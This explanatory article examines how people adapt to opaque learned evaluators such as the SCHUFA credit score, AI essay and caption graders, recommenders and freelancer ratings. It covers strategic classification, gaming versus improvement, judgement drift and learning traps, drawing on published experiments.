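# How people adapt to opaque learned evaluators, and what it does to their judgement

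## What is an opaque learned evaluator, and what does adapting to one involve?

A learned evaluator is a model trained on data to score, rank or classify what people do or produce. Banks use such models to judge loan applicants, and testing organisations use them to mark essays. A training program, not a person, derives the model's rule from past examples, such as old loans with a record of whether the borrower repaid. The owner then applies the rule to new cases. People who know that a model will judge them often change what they do. Computer scientists and economists study these changes because they affect the quality of the work and the meaning of the score.

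### Three learned evaluators

The most familiar case is the credit classifier. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), says the German credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Firms routinely consult the bureau when someone opens a current account or takes out a mobile phone contract. SCHUFA says it uses two methods, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the person will pay. Gradient tree boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, fits each one to the errors the earlier trees left, and adds up their outputs. Both methods learn from examples, and SCHUFA's staff check and adjust the result.

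A language model can grade writing without any list of features. The examiner gives it an essay and the marking criteria, and the model returns a mark. *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Yong He, 2025) reviewed 29 studies of essay scoring and found that these models can approximate human marks, but that questions of fairness and validity remain largely open. A model's marks can also track human marks and still be consistently higher or lower. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which the AI marks tended to be higher.

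The last case, the reward model, scores the outputs of AI systems. Its developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer they prefer, and fit a model that gives every answer a number r. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. A reward model therefore evaluates people only when someone applies it to human work, such as scoring text that people wrote or checking the choices of a labeller (a person paid to compare AI answers) against the model's scores.

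### Secrecy and complexity

An evaluator is opaque when the people it judges cannot see its rule, or can see it but cannot follow it. Many firms choose to keep their rules secret and retrain the model from time to time as behaviour shifts, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, call the "industry approach". A rule can also be too complex to follow. If an owner published the billions of numbers inside a language model, a student would be no closer to knowing what earns an essay a high mark. The owner may not know either. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, still ask what the AI is doing when it judges writing, a year after their organisation, No More Marking, brought AI judges into its assessments.

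Disclosure ends secrecy, but it helps with complexity only if the rule is simple enough to read. SCHUFA has tried to deal with both through a new score, announced in March 2026 and based on twelve criteria. Each criterion carries points, which add up to a total between 100 and 999, and anyone can redo the sum. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. An evaluator is transparent when the people it judges can see its whole rule, which describes this score better than SCHUFA's business as a whole. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, summarises research by two German news organisations that found a separate mortgage score, which lenders query about 300 times a week, and a pool of 40 criteria from which some large customers can draw data. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. The six older industry scores also remain in use until the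 end of 2028. According to SCHUFA's undated notice *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the older scores' former users had adopted the new one.

So a borrower may know one rule completely and still face a decision based on another. German law also hasn't settled how much a credit bureau must explain. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside rulings on what SCHUFA has to tell people about its scoring, and four cases must be reheard in Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

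### Target, proxy and Goodhart's law

The target is the quality that matters, and the proxy is the measurable thing the evaluator scores instead. A lender cares about repayment, which lies in the future, so it scores things like the age of a person's oldest credit card. Consistent scores don't show that the proxy is close to the target. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on every pupil's result, so the test is reliable, but it covers one small part of writing and is weak evidence about the rest.

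A proxy can work well as long as nobody tries to influence it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, until parents heard about it and bought books that nobody reads. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975 in work on monetary policy.

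An invented evaluator makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a company scores its employees' reports with the rule

score = 0.5 × length + 0.3 × vocabulary + 0.2 × argument,

where each feature runs from 0 to 100 and a report passes at 60. The target is a good report. A writer whose draft stands at 50 for length, 50 for vocabulary and 60 for argument scores 25 + 15 + 12 = 52, which is 8 short. Each point of length adds 0.5 to the score, so 16 more points of length are enough. Vocabulary would take about 27 points. Argument would take 40, which means raising it to a perfect 100. If a point costs the same effort everywhere, the writer pads. Work on the argument becomes the cheaper route only when a point of argument costs less than two-fifths as much as a point of length, and most people who have written reports would expect the reverse.

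### The basic model of strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected person changes only if the cheapest acceptable y costs less than 2, and someone already accepted changes nothing. Jury's payoff is the probability that f gives y the label that was correct for the original features x. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a paper on predictions that alter the behaviour they predict, still uses this definition of the game.

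Suppose the report writer is playing this game, and each point of change in any feature costs 0.1. The writer pads the report, because padding enough to pass costs 1.6 and a pass is worth 2. Improving the vocabulary enough would cost about 2.7 and improving the argument 4, so a writer who could not pad would rather fail than revise. At a cost of 2, a writer can add 20 points of length, which raises the score by 10. Every writer with an honest score between 50 and 60 and enough room to add length will therefore pass. The company can raise the pass mark to 70 to exclude these reports again, but then writers with honest scores between 60 and 70 must pad reports that were already good enough. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "social burden" for such a raised bar.

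How people divide their effort among the features depends on how the cost of changing a feature grows. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, analyse threshold rules of the same form as the report score. When each point of a feature costs the same as the last, people put all their effort into the feature with the best return. When cost grows with the square of the change, each further point costs more, and people spread their effort in proportion to weight divided by cost. With equal costs across features, the report writer would then add about 10.5 points of length, 6.3 of vocabulary and 4.2 of argument. Length still gets the largest share, but the argument also improves a little.

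The model excludes that last effect because Jury's accuracy depends on the original features, which makes every change a distortion. But Björkegren and colleagues point out that an exam may induce students to study and learn. Here, adaptation means any change a person makes because of what the evaluator rewards, or what the person believes it rewards. Gaming is adaptation that raises the score without raising the target quality, and improvement is adaptation that raises both. Padding a report is gaming if the added pages make it no better. Telling gaming from improvement in real work requires a measure of quality other than the score.

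### How people learn the rule, and what changes in them

In Hardt and colleagues' model, Contestant knows the classifier f exactly, but most people who face a real evaluator have to find out what it rewards. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would stop people from finding out, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from outcomes. In Germany, a public campaign collected people's SCHUFA data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score. Ghalme and colleagues cite the campaign as evidence that people who cannot see a classifier try to learn it from the media or from their friends' results.

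Some people have only scores to go on. The report writer might add 10 points of length, watch the score rise from 52 to 57, and conclude that each point of length adds half a point to the score. That inference holds only if nothing else in the draft changed. If the company had returned only a pass or fail, the writer would have seen two failures and learned much less. Borrowers have still managed to adapt to some lenders in developing countries that compute credit scores from the way people use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation became common as borrowers learned which behaviours raised their limits. They cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which getting a larger loan in future was among the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account.

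An owner can also reveal part of the rule by offering an explanation. This may list how much each feature contributed to the result. Or it may be a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have given a better result, such as "with 16 more points of length, this report would have passed." That statement is true, but it leads the writer to pad the report. Full disclosure gives the writer the weights and the pass mark. The writer can then calculate the easiest way to pass, although people can misjudge weights even when they can see them. Owners do not always gain from withholding the rule. Secrecy can reduce accuracy, a loss that Ghalme and colleagues call the "price of opacity".

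Adapting to an opaque learned evaluator can change a person's behaviour, mental model or judgement. Suppose a model scores a writer's reports. The writer's behaviour changes if they start writing longer drafts. Their mental model is their picture of how the evaluator reaches its scores and where it errs, for example that the score depends on length and hardly at all on reasoning. Their judgement changes if they start to believe that longer reports are better. Judgement drift is a shift in a person's own standards toward the model's that persists when the model is absent. An example is the writer marking down a colleague's short report that the model will never score.

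These changes need not go together. vzbv collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people felt forced to consider how changing provider or signing a new contract would affect their score. One rejected the criterion about the oldest credit card because it seemed to reward living on credit for a long time. Another could not tell which factors had lowered the score or how to raise it, even though the criteria were published. People can evidently feel pressure to obey a rule that they do not understand or do not accept. Because the advice centres picked out striking cases, the complaints do not show how common such reactions are.

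The differences matter for oversight, which is people's ability to notice and correct a model's mistakes. A writer who pads a report knowing that this exploits a weakness in the evaluator could tell the company about the weakness, but one whose standards have drifted would see nothing to correct in the same report.

### Evaluators and advisers

Much research on AI and human judgement concerns a different arrangement, in which a model advises a person who then decides, as when a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer sees a risk estimate. Some systems both evaluate and advise. The new SCHUFA score gives the applicant and the bank the same figure, which evaluates the applicant and advises the bank. A writing tool that grades a draft and proposes edits also does both. Advising and deciding are not always separate either. The European Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a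 score counts as an automated decision about a person when it decisively determines whether they get a contract, as vzbv explains.

People advised by a model and people scored by one differ most in their incentives. A loan officer who follows bad advice makes a bad loan, and so has a reason to look for the model's mistakes and override them. An applicant gains from a high score even if it is wrong, and so has a reason to keep quiet about mistakes in their favour. Advice also usually arrives before the decision and concerns the case being decided, while a score typically arrives after the work is done, and the person has to guess the reasons for it. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise distinguish research on AI-assisted decisions from their own work on people judged by a classifier.

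Findings about advisers may therefore not hold for evaluators, which could change people's judgement less than advisers do, or more. Someone who takes advice may treat it as evidence about the case and revise their opinion, whereas someone who wants a pass can give the evaluator what it rewards while privately thinking the rule foolish. But an evaluator rewards agreement, and may do so hundreds of times, so a habit people adopt to earn the reward could become a standard they believe in. An experiment in which people only receive recommendations cannot settle which of these happens under scoring, because its participants have no score to earn.

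## What do people assume an AI evaluator wants before it gives any feedback?

Applicants screened by an AI usually have no earlier scores to learn from, only a general idea of what AI is like. Laws in the EU, Illinois and New York City require organisations to disclose that they use AI to assess people, so more applicants know that a model will assess them, but not what it rewards. In several experiments, people who were told who or what would evaluate them changed their behaviour even though they received no feedback. Adaptation can therefore start from assumptions that are not based on the evaluator itself.

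### Stressing logic for an AI assessor

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people who expect an AI assessor emphasize their analytical traits and play down their intuition and emotion. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to an invented college. The researchers told some of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and told the rest that a person would. They did not describe the task, so participants could not infer from it which approach would work better. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7 for agreement. Agreement with analytical statements averaged 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations. Agreement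 with intuitive statements averaged 4.20 with the AI and 4.82 with the human. Four replications also found the effect, with sizes between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations.

These participants had nothing to gain from their answers, but in a later experiment, a ranking task decided which of 1,789 people qualified for a research pool. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well they described them. The sum of the analytical attributes' ranks could range from 10 (all ranked first) to 26 (all ranked last), with 18 being an even mix. People who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes slightly higher, with a median sum of 16, compared with 18 for those who expected a human. That difference is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

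The effect also appeared among 278 freelancers who applied for one of two otherwise identical event-planning jobs on Upwork. On a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7), applicants for the AI-assessed job rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for the other job. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment in this study, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence.

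Knowing more about AI does not seem to protect people from this effect. In a representative US sample of 1,166 people, it did not vary reliably with AI literacy, attitudes to AI or everyday use of AI, but it was somewhat stronger among younger people.

Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that AI prioritizes analytical qualities. Participants in the college experiment rated how strongly their assessor did so, and the average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. In a mediation analysis, expecting an AI raised this belief by 1.61 points, and each point of belief was associated with 0.18 more points of analytical approach. The belief's estimated share of the effect is the product of these two figures, or about 0.3 points of the 0.41-point gap. But participants reported both the belief and their approach in the same questionnaire, so these results cannot establish which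 caused which.

The researchers therefore tried to change the belief. They gave the ranking task to 2,321 people and asked one group to write down beforehand why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. That group's median was 20, the same as with a human assessor, while people who faced the algorithm without the exercise had a median of 18. Another experiment told people more bluntly that it was a misjudgement to think algorithms cannot process emotion and intuition. The median then rose to 21, above the human-assessor group's 20. Many people quit when they reached the writing exercise, which weakens the comparison. The first reflection group lost 196 people, and each of the others lost fewer than 30. The blunt instruction also came close to telling people which attributes to favour. Even so, people's behaviour changed with the belief in both experiments.

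Many employers use AI for the early rounds and leave the final decision to a person. When Goergen and colleagues described such a process, the median was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Having a person make the final decision reduces the effect but does not remove it.

The effect could change who gets a job. The researchers had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart, and changed the assessor for some of them. In the first round, people who expected no assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. The average was 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI, more than twice as far from the no-assessment average. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only candidates above 6, 27% of participants would have been selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

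No employer selected anyone in this study, and the 27% needs careful reading. People who switched assessors averaged 6.00 under the AI, so a small shift in scores moves many of them across a cut-off of 6, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. Answers also vary between sittings, so some people would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor both times. The experiment does show that people can describe themselves differently without having changed, which is gaming if the evaluator rewards the new description.

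### Longer captions for ChatGPT

Changing a self-description takes little effort. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) instead studied a paid task, in which 208 people wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 images of daily life. The researchers told 105 of them that ChatGPT would evaluate their captions and 103 that a human would. Everyone saw the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its image. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded both groups' captions, so the researchers could compare quality regardless of who decided the bonus.

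| Average per caption | Expected a human | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time taken | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The students and ChatGPT seem to disagree about which group did better, and length accounts for most of the disagreement. An extra 100 characters went with about one more point from the students but only half a point from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's 22 extra characters correspond to roughly 0.22 points from the students, more than the group's lead of 0.10. For captions of the same length, both students and ChatGPT gave the ChatGPT group lower scores, by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation depending on the measure. This comparison is less reliable than the raw averages because the choice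 of evaluator changed caption length, so captions of equal length may come from different sorts of writers in the two groups.

Almog and colleagues use pasting as their main sign that someone had outside help, from an AI tool or elsewhere. Pasting explains the time difference, which disappears once pasted and typed captions are compared separately, but not the lower quality, since the students gave pasted captions higher grades. The near-doubling rests on fairly few people. Across both groups, 26 participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and about ten such people would be enough to produce the gap between the groups.

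The bonus scheme rules out the obvious explanation for careless work, which is that people expect ChatGPT to grade generously. Each caption competed only with captions graded by the same evaluator. If ChatGPT added a point to every grade, the order and the bonuses would stay the same, so believing it was generous gave writers no reason to try less. It would have given them a reason if every caption graded 7 or more had earned a dollar, because they could then have expected to reach 7 with less work.

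Other beliefs about marking could still matter. Someone who thinks ChatGPT cannot tell a careful caption from a merely long one would expect care to earn little, even when pay depends on rank. Almog and colleagues suggest that people writing for a human expected the reader to prefer concise, polished writing. People may also care more about a human's approval. Participants rated how happy a high score from their evaluator made them, and those with a human evaluator averaged 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for those with ChatGPT.

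A separate cause of the pasting may be that people do not want a human to see them relying on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tested this with AI as the adviser and a human as the evaluator. Workers relied on AI recommendations 30.5% of the time in private, and 14% less when a human resources specialist could see that they were. So a person who pastes more for ChatGPT may have no theory about what it rewards, and may only feel less embarrassed.

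People sometimes produce less when an AI evaluates them. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a paper on AI job interviews, cites studies in which candidates spoke less, showed fewer expressions and made less effort to manage the impression they gave. It attributes this largely to stress, uncertainty and the lack of a responding listener. Interviewees normally rely on nods and follow-up questions to know when to go on, while a captioner can add a sentence without anyone reacting.

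### Teaching a recommender

A recommender system chooses what to show people next based on their past behaviour. It classifies their tastes without grading them, and they often want it to get those tastes right. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people change their behaviour to influence what such a system learns.

One study analysed how 657 people used a custom-built music player in five-minute listening sessions. The songs came in random order whatever the listener did, so differences between groups had to come from the instructions. Participants who read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, while those who read that it would give more weight to listening time used them on 6.4. Mentioning likes may have prompted people to press the buttons, which could explain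 some of the gap. But the listening-time group, whose instructions never mentioned the buttons, also used them on about three fewer songs than people who received no information. Prompting cannot easily explain that difference, and the group apparently assumed that likes mattered less.

The researchers separately told about half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's taste. On average, those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have moved through the songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from.

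Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the buttons mattered most to people who expected recommendations. It should have if people press buttons to shape their own recommendations, so habit or a wish to be helpful may also play a part. Still, about 47% of participants described such tactics in their ordinary use of online platforms, according to ChatGPT's classification of their written answers. One had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. People can thus send a single false signal to make the model's overall estimate of their tastes more accurate, which is rarely the aim of someone polishing a job application.

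### Are the beliefs accurate, and would they survive feedback?

Whether an AI evaluator favours analytical people depends on the system. Goergen and colleagues did not compare the belief that it does with what real hiring tools reward, and they warn that the belief may be wrong because AI is becoming better at detecting and imitating emotion. The caption experiment allows a rough check, since students and ChatGPT both graded every caption. Both rewarded length, but the students rewarded it twice as strongly. If people kept their captions short to please a human reader, as the researchers guess, they did the opposite of what the human graders rewarded.

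*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) provides a better test, in which people who misjudged their chances could lose money. In the study, 1,191 UK residents wrote a short application about their performance on an arithmetic task. Each person then decided whether to apply under different evaluators, including a human alone and ChatGPT alone. Applicants received £16 if they ranked first of four candidates and nothing otherwise, while people who stayed out received a guaranteed £4. Applying therefore paid more on average only for someone with more than a 25% chance of ranking first. The evaluators ranked everyone, including those who stayed out, so the researchers could see what those people would have earned by applying.

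When ChatGPT replaced the human evaluator, the share applying fell from 33.4% to 28.8% among women and from 33.1% to 30.0% among men. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task received the strongest ChatGPT evaluations of any group, but only 19.2% of them applied when ChatGPT alone decided, compared with 23.4% when a human did. That drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dislike of risk may explain why many of them took the £4, but the prizes were the same under both evaluators. The researchers also found that these women were systematically underconfident about how they would score. A wrong belief about an evaluator can therefore keep good candidates from applying, which also keeps them from receiving a score that might correct the belief.

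None of these experiments shows whether people would keep their beliefs after getting feedback. Irlenbusch and colleagues withheld all results until after the decisions. The captioners could not learn their bonuses as they went, because no ranking was possible until everyone had written. Goergen and colleagues' participants still responded to a change of assessor after four days or more, but they had learned nothing in between about what earned a place. Cen and colleagues say they left open the question of learning through repeated use.

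The belief that AI prefers logic may be easy to dislodge, because a few minutes of writing cancelled its effect on the ranking task. Feedback may work less well than the writing exercise, since people get it only on the behaviour they tried. An applicant who stresses logic and gets the job will probably credit the logic, and cannot see how a warmer application would have done. If the application fails, the applicant may decide that it was not logical enough.

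## How much can people learn from scores alone?

People who start with a wrong idea of what an evaluator rewards can correct it by trying something else and comparing the scores. How quickly they do this depends on how much they learn from each score, how many possible rules they have to tell apart, and what they lose when an attempt fails.

### Learning from a pass or fail

Suppose a company passes a report only if it contains every item on a secret checklist. The writer knows of ten items that might be on it, such as a summary, a chart or a budget. Each item is either on the checklist or off it, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible checklists. Each pass or fail gives the writer at most one bit of information, so nine attempts can produce only 2^9 = 512 different sequences of results. That is too few to tell 1,024 checklists apart, so the writer needs at least ten attempts to be sure of identifying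 the right one.

Ten scores are enough if the writer chooses the reports well. A report with all ten items is certain to pass, so the writer can leave out one item at a time and check whether the report still passes. If it fails without a chart, the chart is on the checklist; otherwise it isn't. Each result rules out half of the remaining checklists. Starting with an empty report and adding items works much less well. A report with only a chart would fail under 1,022 of the 1,024 possible checklists, so a writer who sees it fail learns almost nothing.

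People therefore learn most from attempts whose results they cannot predict. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates people who choose their attempts this way, by keeping track of the rules the owner may plausibly be using and trying the easiest change that would pass under some of those rules and fail under others. Real people can hardly do that in their heads for hundreds of rules. They also have a reason to avoid the most informative attempts, which are as likely to fail as to pass. A writer who only submits reports with a 90% chance of passing gets about 0.47 bits of information from each, and would need at least 21 reports, on average, to collect ten bits.

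These figures assume that every result is correct. If one in ten is wrong at random, each result carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from ten attempts to about 19. If one in five is wrong, it rises to about 36. More attempts do not help when two features always appear together. A writer who includes both a chart and a budget in every report cannot find out which one counts. Someone who submits one report a week also needs ten weeks to make ten attempts, and if the company retrains its model during that time, the early results reflect a rule that no longer applies.

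### Learning from a number

People can learn much more from a numerical score. In the earlier example, 10 more points of length raised the report writer's score from 52 to 57. Adding 10 points of vocabulary instead would raise it to 55, and adding 10 points of argument would raise it to 54. The writer could work out all three weights from those four scores. For a linear rule with ten features, eleven scores would be enough to learn whether each feature counts and how much.

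Noise in the scores slows this learning more for small effects than for large ones. If marks for the same report vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the writer would need about three reports with the extra length and three without before the 5-point gain was twice its standard error. For the 2-point gain from a better argument, the writer would need about 18 reports with the better argument and 18 without. People who learn from noisy scores will therefore tend to discover the most heavily weighted features first. In this example, the writer would learn to pad reports long before learning that reasoning counts.

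Many will stop there, since they can pass without knowing the whole rule. A writer who discovers that length helps can pad every report and never think about the other two features, satisfying the evaluator easily while still not knowing most of what it rewards.

Separate scores for separate criteria should help, provided that each criterion is graded independently. When Almog and colleagues were preparing their caption experiment, they found that if they asked ChatGPT to grade all three criteria at once, it sometimes gave identical grades and the same justification for several of them. A writer learns no more from three grades that always agree than from one. The researchers solved this by asking for each grade in a separate prompt, but a writer who sees only the grades could not tell whether an evaluator's owner had done the same.

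### Feeding aliens by trial and error

Linear rules are easier to learn from scores than rules in which features interact. If one feature helps only when another is already right, changing one feature at a time may have no visible effect. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested people on rules with such interactions, using an online game. Players had 12 rounds to find out what to feed a pack of aliens. In each round they chose zero to six leaves of each of five plants, which allows 7^5 = 16,807 different feeds. A model trained on artificial data scored the feed, and the pack grew or shrank by up to ten aliens depending on the score. The pack started at 20 and could not fall below two.

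After every second round, all players saw a summary of their last two feeds and what had happened to the pack. A randomly chosen group also received counterfactual explanations, which showed a feed that would have worked better. The other players had only the summaries, so their performance measures how well people learn from outcomes alone.

In the harder version, each added leaf of one plant helped, up to five, but only if the feed also contained one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. The easier version had no condition on the third plant. The researchers recruited 45 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded a few whose data failed quality checks.

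| | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that mattered | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Feeds that could make the pack grow | at most 12% | at most 29% |
| Players analysed without explanations | 19 | 21 |
| Players analysed with explanations | 20 | 22 |
| Result without explanations | nobody above the minimum of two aliens by round 12 | some players' packs grew |
| Explanation group clearly ahead from | round 9 | round 5 |

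A player in the harder version who had both conditions wrong could fix one and see no benefit, like the writer whose report contains only a chart. The minimum pack size of two aliens made this worse. Two bad rounds could shrink a pack from 20 to the minimum, and after that every harmful feed left it at two. Players could no longer tell a slightly bad feed from a terrible one, so the numerical score became close to a pass or fail.

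In the survey afterwards, players without explanations in the harder version gave an average rating of 4.1 for understanding the feedback but only 1.2 for being able to use it. Players without explanations learned more in the easier version, but only 57% of them identified the plant whose leaves made the pack grow, whereas everyone with explanations did.

Players had only twelve rounds, and the groups were small. People with more at stake than a possible $1 bonus might also have experimented more carefully. Kuhl and colleagues chose aliens so that nobody would start with relevant knowledge or beliefs, which makes the result easier to interpret but the task less like a job application. They could not rule out that some players settled on a wrong idea early and then looked only for evidence that confirmed it.

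*Search on Rugged Landscapes* reports a laboratory experiment in which the payoff from each choice depended on the others. People stayed close to their current combination after success and gradually tried more distant ones after repeated failure. They also tended to give up on small improvements too early. Large changes are reasonable when small ones do nothing, but they alter several features at once, so even when one succeeds, the person is unsure what caused the success.

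### Freelancers with a secret rating

People whose income depends on a score have far more reason to work out the rule behind it than players of a game do. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years, through interviews, archives and observation as a registered user. During that time the platform changed its rating system. Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* reports that the old rating combined clients' scores for each project and gave more weight to valuable projects. Freelancers could game it easily, and nearly all of them had close to five stars, so it did little to help clients choose between them. The platform replaced it with an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret, and far fewer freelancers received top scores.

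Simulations suggest why an owner would do this. In one simulation in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), a classifier was right 88.4% of the time when the simulated people knew its rule, and 99.2% when they knew only that it was one of three possible rules. The platform's algorithm may not have been a learned evaluator in the strict sense, but someone who sees only the results faces much the same problem with a secret formula as with a secret model.

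Freelancers saw their ratings rise, fall or stay the same at the end of a project, often without knowing why. In a post for the Marxist Sociology Blog, Rahman quotes a highly rated freelancer who compared the experience to getting a class grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers who thought they had worked out the algorithm struggled to confirm it, because either it had changed or other people reported that it worked differently for them. Rahman's later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), extends the argument to employers in general, who can use algorithms to change the rules without notice or explanation.

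Gaskell quotes Rahman's surprise that the most experienced and successful freelancers had no particular advantage in figuring out the algorithm. More attempts should teach people more only if the rule stays the same and they can tell what differed between attempts. Interviews can't rule out that some freelancers had adapted correctly without being able to say how.

Rahman found that some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their rating, while others restricted their activity on the platform. Their response depended on how successful they were overall, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their rating had dropped before. In Gaskell's account, highly rated freelancers who depended on the platform tended to experiment after a recent drop, hoping to recover their old rating. Those whose rating had not dropped restricted their activity to protect it.

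According to Rahman's own post, dependent freelancers whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside the platform, at the risk of suspension. Those who did not depend on the platform looked for work elsewhere. Gaskell treats moving clients off the platform as a way of restricting activity, so the two accounts differ on what dependent freelancers did after a drop. The accounts may cover freelancers with different levels of success, since Gaskell refers only to the highly rated.

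Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Rahman's business school, gives examples of how freelancers protect their ratings. Some offered a discount in return for a high rating, or asked a trusted client to split one project into several contracts so they could collect several good ratings. Others cancelled a job that was going badly and gave up the pay. These tactics are forms of gaming, and freelancers can use them without knowing much about the algorithm except that good ratings from clients probably help.

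### Superstitious learning

In an earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), Rahman called the freelancers' behaviour "superstitious reactivity", because they could never verify whether their actions affected their success. Superstitious learning happens when a person credits a good result to something that did not cause it. Suppose a freelancer starts answering messages within minutes, offers a discount and rewrites their profile. Their rating goes up, and they credit the fast replies. If the discount was the cause, they will not find out while they keep doing all three.

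Chance can produce the same mistake. If ratings were equally likely to rise or fall after each project, whatever freelancers did, about 125 of every 1,000 freelancers who adopted a useless habit would see their rating rise after each of their next three projects. They would have what looks like good evidence for the habit, and would be the most likely to recommend it to others.

People who experiment after their rating drops are especially likely to credit a change that made no difference. If bad luck caused part of the drop, the rating will probably recover somewhat at the next project even if they change nothing, so whatever they tried will appear to have worked. According to Gaskell, highly rated freelancers who relied on the platform did much of their experimenting right after a drop.

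False beliefs about a score can last because testing them is risky. A freelancer who believes that fast replies protect their rating could check by replying slowly for a month. They would lose work if the belief is right and gain only some free time if it is wrong. Replying quickly seems safer, so they keep doing it and don't find out whether the belief is true.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a "learning trap". Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe their experiment, in which people chose whether to open packages. They lost a point for opening a package that was both blue and square, earned a point for opening any other, and earned nothing for leaving a package closed. People who saw only the results of packages they opened came to focus on one feature, such as colour. Those who also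 saw what the unopened packages would have earned them learned to use both features.

Someone falls into the trap when they open a blue square, lose a point and decide to avoid blue packages. They never open a blue circle, so they never learn that blue circles earn points. If half the packages are blue, half are square and the two features are independent, this person earns an average of 0.5 points per package, while someone who knows the full rule earns 0.75. But the person gains points steadily and never loses any, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) likewise attributes the persistence of such traps to feedback that depends on what people choose.

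Adults may be more prone to these traps than children. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its structure better, although exploring can lead to more losses along the way. Adults whose income depends on a rating have good reason to explore less. The freelancers who restricted their activity may have been sensibly protecting their income, while learning less about what determined it.

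The same mechanism could preserve the belief that an AI assessor rewards logic. Unlike the freelancers, applicants who play down their intuition may not notice that they are avoiding anything.

### When attempts are cheap

Much of this difficulty comes from attempts being few and costly, and AI evaluators could change that. Almog and colleagues paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade the 4,160 captions from their experiment, and the students spent an average of 54 hours each. Grading the same captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming. Excluding the programming, ChatGPT cost about 0.3 cents per caption, compared with about $1.56 for the three human grades.

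At such prices, an owner could let people test as many drafts as they liked before submitting one. If the evaluator is a publicly available model, people could run the tests themselves, if they could guess the owner's instructions closely enough. Private attempts would remove the penalty for failure that keeps people in learning traps, and a writer could test the same draft several times to average out the noise.

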